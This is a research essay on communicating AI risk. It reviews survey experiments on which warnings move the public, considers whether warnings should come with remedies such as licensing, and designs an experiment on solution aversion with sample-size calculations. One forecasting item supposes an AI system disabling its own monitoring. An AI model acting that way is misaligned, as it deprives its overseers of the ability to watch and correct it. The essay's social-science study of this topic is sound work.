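Campaigners may care more about whether people will act than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. People saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times.

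Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

These scores are relative. Someone who finds all 18 messages moving still has to choose a worst one each time, so even the lowest-scoring theme could persuade many people. The test also doesn't measure whether people believe AI is dangerous. A person may accept that AI could kill everyone and still find job loss a better reason to write to a politician.

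Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death, though they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this reluctance applies to AI. They predict that most of the public will actively dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential threats slightly increased people's belief in the threat, which fits poorly with that prediction. Both studies' findings could be true if people accept the message but don't want to act on it.

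They advise campaigning on jobs, children and other familiar concerns, and steering the resulting pressure towards safety testing, audits, liability and transparency, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. Justifying the same policies by different dangers might win support from people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. It also gives critics an argument, because a speaker who gives different reasons for the same rules at different times seems to have wanted the rules anyway. Listeners who believe this have grounds to discount all of the warnings.

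### Speakers and parties

The same warning can have different effects depending on who gives it. There is little evidence about this for AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. Attributing the message to a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

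Neither of those speakers obviously stood to gain from the policy, so the experiment does not test critics' most common suspicion, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules. Comparing an AI executive with a researcher who had given up a fortune in shares would be more revealing.

The table sorts the experiments by what the researchers varied. It leaves out Field's small groups and the studies that only compared people before and after.

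| What varied | Study | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hoes and Gilardi, 10,800 people in three experiments | AI's capacity to cause existential harm | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Danger | Bingaman and colleagues | Support for developing AI | 55% after a one-sentence warning, 58% without it |
| Danger | Mock news articles, about 3,000 people | AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas | Risk and benefit readers 1.2 points apart on a seven-point scale |
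| Danger | *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, 993 people | AI's effect on quantitative skills | 0.43 standard deviations more negative |
| Danger | Trippenbach and colleagues, 1,063 people | Which message would make them act | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Danger and remedy together | Battiston and colleagues, 11,418 people | Whether politicians should intervene | Up 6.7 points (pessimistic), down 2.6 (optimistic) |
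| Speaker, as well as the message | Brodeur and colleagues, 2,142 people | AI's effect on the environment | Little difference between scientist and journalist |
| Remedy alone | None | | |
| Party alone | None | | |

### Should a warning come with a remedy?

People who think AI is dangerous have to decide whether to propose a policy when they warn others. A warning alone gives listeners less to object to. If the speaker also proposes a policy, such as licensing, listeners may dislike it, take it as a sign of the speaker's politics, or suspect that the speaker wanted it all along.

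In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele said that "just follow the science" does not work because policy mixes evidence with values and preferences. He would rather have scientists explain how they produce, test and revise their findings. An AI researcher following this advice would describe how a system behaved in a safety test and argue for licensing on another occasion, as an ordinary citizen.

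The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 warned of AI risk without naming a policy, and it drew wide agreement. Its signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, and Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. But nobody polled a version that ended with a call for licensing. Agreement might have fallen to 50%, or it might have stayed at 70% because regulation of AI is popular.

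The main drawback of separating the warning from the remedy is that the warning alone may look idle or evasive. If someone says that AI could kill everyone but proposes nothing, listeners may wonder whether they mean it. Those who do believe the warning may decide that nothing can be done. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from narratives of "inevitable harms" and towards how people can design AI for the public good.

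Not mentioning a remedy may not stop people from thinking about it, since a reader who expects a ban can react to it before anyone proposes one. The problem is worse for a speaker with a known position. If Yudkowsky gave a talk on the danger without mentioning shutting down computing clusters, listeners who knew his views could reasonably think he was hiding something.

Kafka and Campbell recommend the compromise of offering several remedies. Someone who hates licences could then accept the danger and support liability. However, people also infer from a remedy how bad the speaker thinks the problem is. Lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction, so a speaker who offers liability as an alternative to a ban may seem to be talking about a smaller danger. Voluntary testing could have the same drawback, particularly if alarming texts reduce people's confidence in testing, as Hou and colleagues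 found.

The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this compromise, since the politician promised two kinds of policy. It increased demand for intervention by less than the pessimistic statement did and made people less willing to sign a petition. But of the signatures people did give, 52% were for the balanced petition. The balanced statement also made a vaguer forecast, so its weaker effect may be unrelated to the number of remedies.

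In the absence of better evidence, a rough calculation suggests that the choice of remedy may matter more than whether to mention one. It borrows the shift that Kahan and colleagues found in their climate experiment, which could change the answers of about 7 people in 100. Suppose that hearing a disliked remedy makes 7% of the people who dislike it stop believing in the danger, and that hearing a welcome one makes 7% of the people who like it start believing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards and 9% opposed them, while 30% chose stopping development. Per 100 listeners, the changes would be:

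- Safety standards: 86 × 0.07 − 9 × 0.07 = about 5 more believers
- Stopping development: 30 × 0.07 − 70 × 0.07 = about 3 fewer believers

The second figure exaggerates the loss because it counts everyone who did not choose a stop as disliking it. The 7% is also a guess when applied to AI, since it comes from how people judged one climate study. If the true figure were 1%, neither choice would matter much.

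The five extra believers in the first result would have accepted the danger because they liked the safety standards, which is solution attraction. A campaigner might therefore mention safety standards at every opportunity, but a speaker who wants people to judge the danger correctly, not just worry more, would have no reason to count those five as a success.

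## What experiment would test the claim directly?

Researchers studying other subjects have already used most of the methods needed for an experiment on AI that varies only the remedy.

### A survey some days earlier

Participants would first rate several remedies, including licensing and an international ban, in a survey that also covered unrelated subjects such as housing. Researchers would then use these ratings to classify participants as supporters or opponents of regulation.

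Asking people about remedies several days before the experiment reduces two problems. If researchers asked only afterward, the text that people had just read might have changed their views on licensing, so the opponents in one group might differ from the opponents in another despite the random assignment. If they asked a minute before, everyone would have regulation in mind while reading the warning, including the people who were meant to read about no remedy. Even after several days, some people will remember the questions.

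The early survey should also ask how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers can then adjust for each person's first answer, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the experiment. Many researchers have avoided asking the same question twice for fear that people would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found similar results, with more precision when they asked twice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 people and found that asking twice shrinks effects slightly. They still recommend it for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss.

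### One warning, five endings

All participants would read the same account of a real safety test, covering what the researchers asked an AI system to do, what it did, and why the result worried them. The account would name the researchers and leave out policy. A computer would then assign each participant one of five texts at random, shown on a separate page. Four of the texts would each propose one remedy: voluntary testing, licensing, an international ban, or a tax credit for companies that develop safety technology. The fifth, for the control group, would be a passage of the same length on an unrelated subject.

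Like green technology in the 2014 experiment, the tax credit is a remedy that opponents of regulation should like, and the early survey would show whether they do. None of the texts should mention a party, promise prosperity or include a picture, because such differences between texts made the climate experiments hard to interpret.

The group shown no remedy supplies the baseline that the 2014 experiment lacked, so researchers could tell aversion to one remedy from attraction to another. At the end of the survey, researchers should ask this group which policies came to mind, since some will have thought of regulation unprompted.

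Readers might still judge the researchers by the remedy, one of the objections Tappin and colleagues raised to experiments of this kind. A notice above the remedy could say that a computer picked it at random from a list and that the researchers who ran the safety test did not propose it. A reader who believes the notice learns nothing about the researchers' motives from the remedy.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann took similar precautions in their study of climate denial. They told participants that a computer would choose which charity received the donation, and they removed the source names from their two videos. They did not report how much these steps changed what people inferred, so a new experiment should measure that. Giving the notice to only half of the licensing group would show how much of any added doubt comes from suspicion of the researchers.

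Dropping people who forgot the notice or rushed through the text could make the groups less comparable, as may have happened in the experiment with mock news articles. Attention checks should therefore come before the computer assigns a remedy, which is where Stoetzer and Zimmermann put theirs. They also dropped people who finished in under a third of the typical time for their group, but planned to repeat the analysis with those people included.

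### Probability, severity and priority

After reading, participants would answer three questions:

- Probability: how likely is it that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control this century, if governments adopt no new policies?
- Severity: if people did permanently lose control of AI, how bad would the results be?
- Priority: where does this danger rank among the problems government should deal with?

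Asking for the probability of catastrophe if no new policies are adopted stops people from giving a lower number merely because they expect licensing to work. Priority needs a separate question because people can rank a danger lower without doubting that it is real.

The survey should also ask how sure people are of their answers. Graham and Yair (2023) studied Americans who endorsed the claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election. About half were confident, and the rest were unsure and guessing. The confident beliefs were stable over time. If a remedy changes only the answers of people who are guessing about AI, it may have little effect on people with settled views.

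### Are the answers sincere?

Some participants may use the questions about danger merely to protest against the remedy. To guard against this, the experiment could let a random half of all participants rate the remedy first. Tests of this method on other topics have had mixed results, and rating the remedy first may also make people think about it more.

As another precaution, the experiment could pay participants for accurate forecasts of nearer-term events than extinction, such as whether a named laboratory will report within six months that one of its systems disabled its own monitoring. If proposing licensing makes its opponents lower their forecasts even when a wrong answer costs them money, they are less likely to be answering in protest.

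Matthew Graham used this method to study economic beliefs in April and May 2025 (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). More than 2,800 Americans predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and a randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus offer and 0.38 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so the money did affect their effort.

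Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine. But if the parties and the payment groups were each of equal size, the margin of error on the change would be about 0.15, and the experiment would not rule out that payment removed as much as 0.21 of the 0.44 gap, nearly half. Graham also told Dolan that about 40% of published estimates in this field find no effect, and he warns against assuming that results on one topic will hold for another. Graham and Yair likewise found only limited evidence of insincere answers about the 2020 election, and they judged predictions of Trump's reinstatement to be sincere.

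The payment rule needs care, because a flat prize for the right answer would not reward people for giving honest probabilities. Stoetzer and Zimmermann used a quadratic rule, under which the payment falls with the square of the error. For a yes-or-no event, a version with a $4 maximum could be:

payment = $4 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 30% earns $3.16 on average by saying 30%, and $2.80 by saying zero. An honest answer earns the most on average, but answering zero in protest costs only 36 cents, which a committed opponent of licensing might happily give up. Larger payments would help discourage this, but the forecasts would still cover only the nearer events, and a person could forecast those honestly while understating the risk of extinction in protest.

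### What each explanation predicts

The table covers opponents of regulation. The no-remedy column compares their estimate of the danger with supporters' estimate. The other columns show how reading about each remedy should change opponents' estimate, compared with opponents who read about no remedy.

| Explanation | No remedy | Voluntary testing | Licensing | International ban | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
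| Solution aversion | Similar to supporters | Little change | Lower | Lowest | Little change |
| Solution attraction | Similar to supporters | Little change | No change | No change | Higher |
| Expressive responding | Similar to supporters | Little change | Lower, but less so if they rate the remedy first | Lower, but less so if they rate the remedy first | Little change |
| Party cues | Lower if party leaders have taken sides | Little change | Lower if they link it to the other party | Lower if they link it to the other party | Higher if they link it to their own party |
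| Suspicion of the speaker's motives | Lower if they already distrust the researchers | No change if they believe the notice | No change if they believe the notice | No change if they believe the notice | No change if they believe the notice |
| Reverse causation | Lower | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Common cause | Lower | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the results would then combine patterns from more than one row. Party cues are the hardest to separate from solution aversion, because readers can still guess the party when the text doesn't name it. Researchers could record party and interest in politics in the early survey, then compare opponents and supporters of licensing within the same party. If Republicans who dislike licensing react to it and those who like it do not, a party label alone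 cannot explain the difference.

Opponents also differ from supporters in ways that no survey fully measures. The experiment could address this by adding two groups and varying how unpleasant the remedy is. Both would read about the same licensing scheme, but one would be told that it would cost each household $5 a year and the other $200. If dislike of a remedy causes doubt about the risk, the $200 group should be more doubtful. Some readers might take the high price as a sign that the danger is serious and raise their estimates of the risk, so lower estimates in the $200 group would be stronger evidence of solution aversion.

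### How many people would it take?

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. To reach that, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 and there are n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations:

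0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 28² = 1,568

That is about 1,570 people in each group, enough to show that licensing changes the average answer. Testing whether licensing affects opponents differently from supporters takes four cells: opponents and supporters, each with and without the licensing text. The standard error is now √(4/m), where m is the number in each cell:

0.1 = 2.8 × √(4/m), so m = 56² = 3,136

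The experiment needs about 12,500 people across its four cells. This is feasible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418. An experiment with two groups of 20, about the size of those in the 2014 climate experiment, can reliably detect only a shift of 2.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.9 standard deviations, or more.

The full design needs more people, about 31,400, because five texts and two kinds of reader make ten cells. Opponents may also be scarce. If only 9% of the sample opposed a remedy, as in Quinnipiac's question about safety standards, even the four-cell comparison would need about 38,300 people. Researchers can solve this by using the early survey to find opponents, then inviting all of them and an equal number of supporters.

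Asking participants about the danger in an early survey and again in the main experiment also reduces the number of people needed. Jordan and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 200 to 600 people with a repeated question, compared with about 1,000 without one. If the correlation between people's two answers is r, the required sample shrinks to roughly 1 − r² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, the ten-cell design would need about 11,300 people instead of 31,400. However, *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that these gains assume the extra measurement does not cause participants to drop out. If one person in five failed to return for the main experiment, about 14,100 would have to take the early survey.

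A target of 0.1 is deliberately strict. In Kahan's geoengineering experiment, the two cultural groups' reactions differed by 0.37 standard deviations, and an experiment with ten cells could detect a difference that large with about 2,300 people. But beliefs about extinction may change less. A very small experiment could also mislead, because any significant result would probably exaggerate the effect. In Gelman's example, a study has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction, and its significant results exaggerate the interaction more than threefold on average.

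Researchers should test directly whether the effect differs between opponents and supporters. The statistics blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of declaring an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in the other. For example, opponents' scores might fall by 0.11 and supporters' by 0.09, with only the first drop statistically significant, even though the two groups reacted almost identically.

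The researchers should also name one main comparison in advance. Four remedies and three questions about danger give twelve comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be 46%. The obvious choice is the effect of proposing licensing on the judged probability of catastrophe, among opponents compared with supporters. The researchers could commit to that choice in a registered report.

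Cheap online panels might be good enough for recruiting participants. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) note that average effects in such samples correspond strongly to those in nationally representative ones, but that whether results carry over depends on how much the effects vary between people. Solution aversion predicts a good deal of variation, so a panel with few committed opponents of regulation could miss most of the effect.

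### What the experiment would miss

Someone who has associated AI safety with government control for years may have come to doubt the danger long before taking the survey. That person would report a low probability in all five groups, which the table lists as a sign of reverse causation or a common cause. To observe solution aversion as it develops, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before a remedy becomes widely known. For example, they could start before a legislature takes up a licensing bill and see whether people who already disliked licensing become more doubtful of the danger once the bill is in the news.

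The results might not apply to experts or officials, who have more influence over policy and more practice in defending a position. There are also too few of them for a precise test. With 500 officials, about as many as Hatz and colleagues surveyed each year, split into four equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in reactions only if it were at least half a standard deviation.

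A licensing requirement described in a survey also doesn't threaten anyone's job or valuable shares. A real bill would, and it might cover only companies whose computing power exceeded a set limit. Researchers could question employees at companies just above and just below that limit, before and after it was announced. If doubt about catastrophic risk rose only at the companies above the limit, the threat of regulation would be a likely cause, although those companies might also have started telling their employees that the danger was exaggerated.
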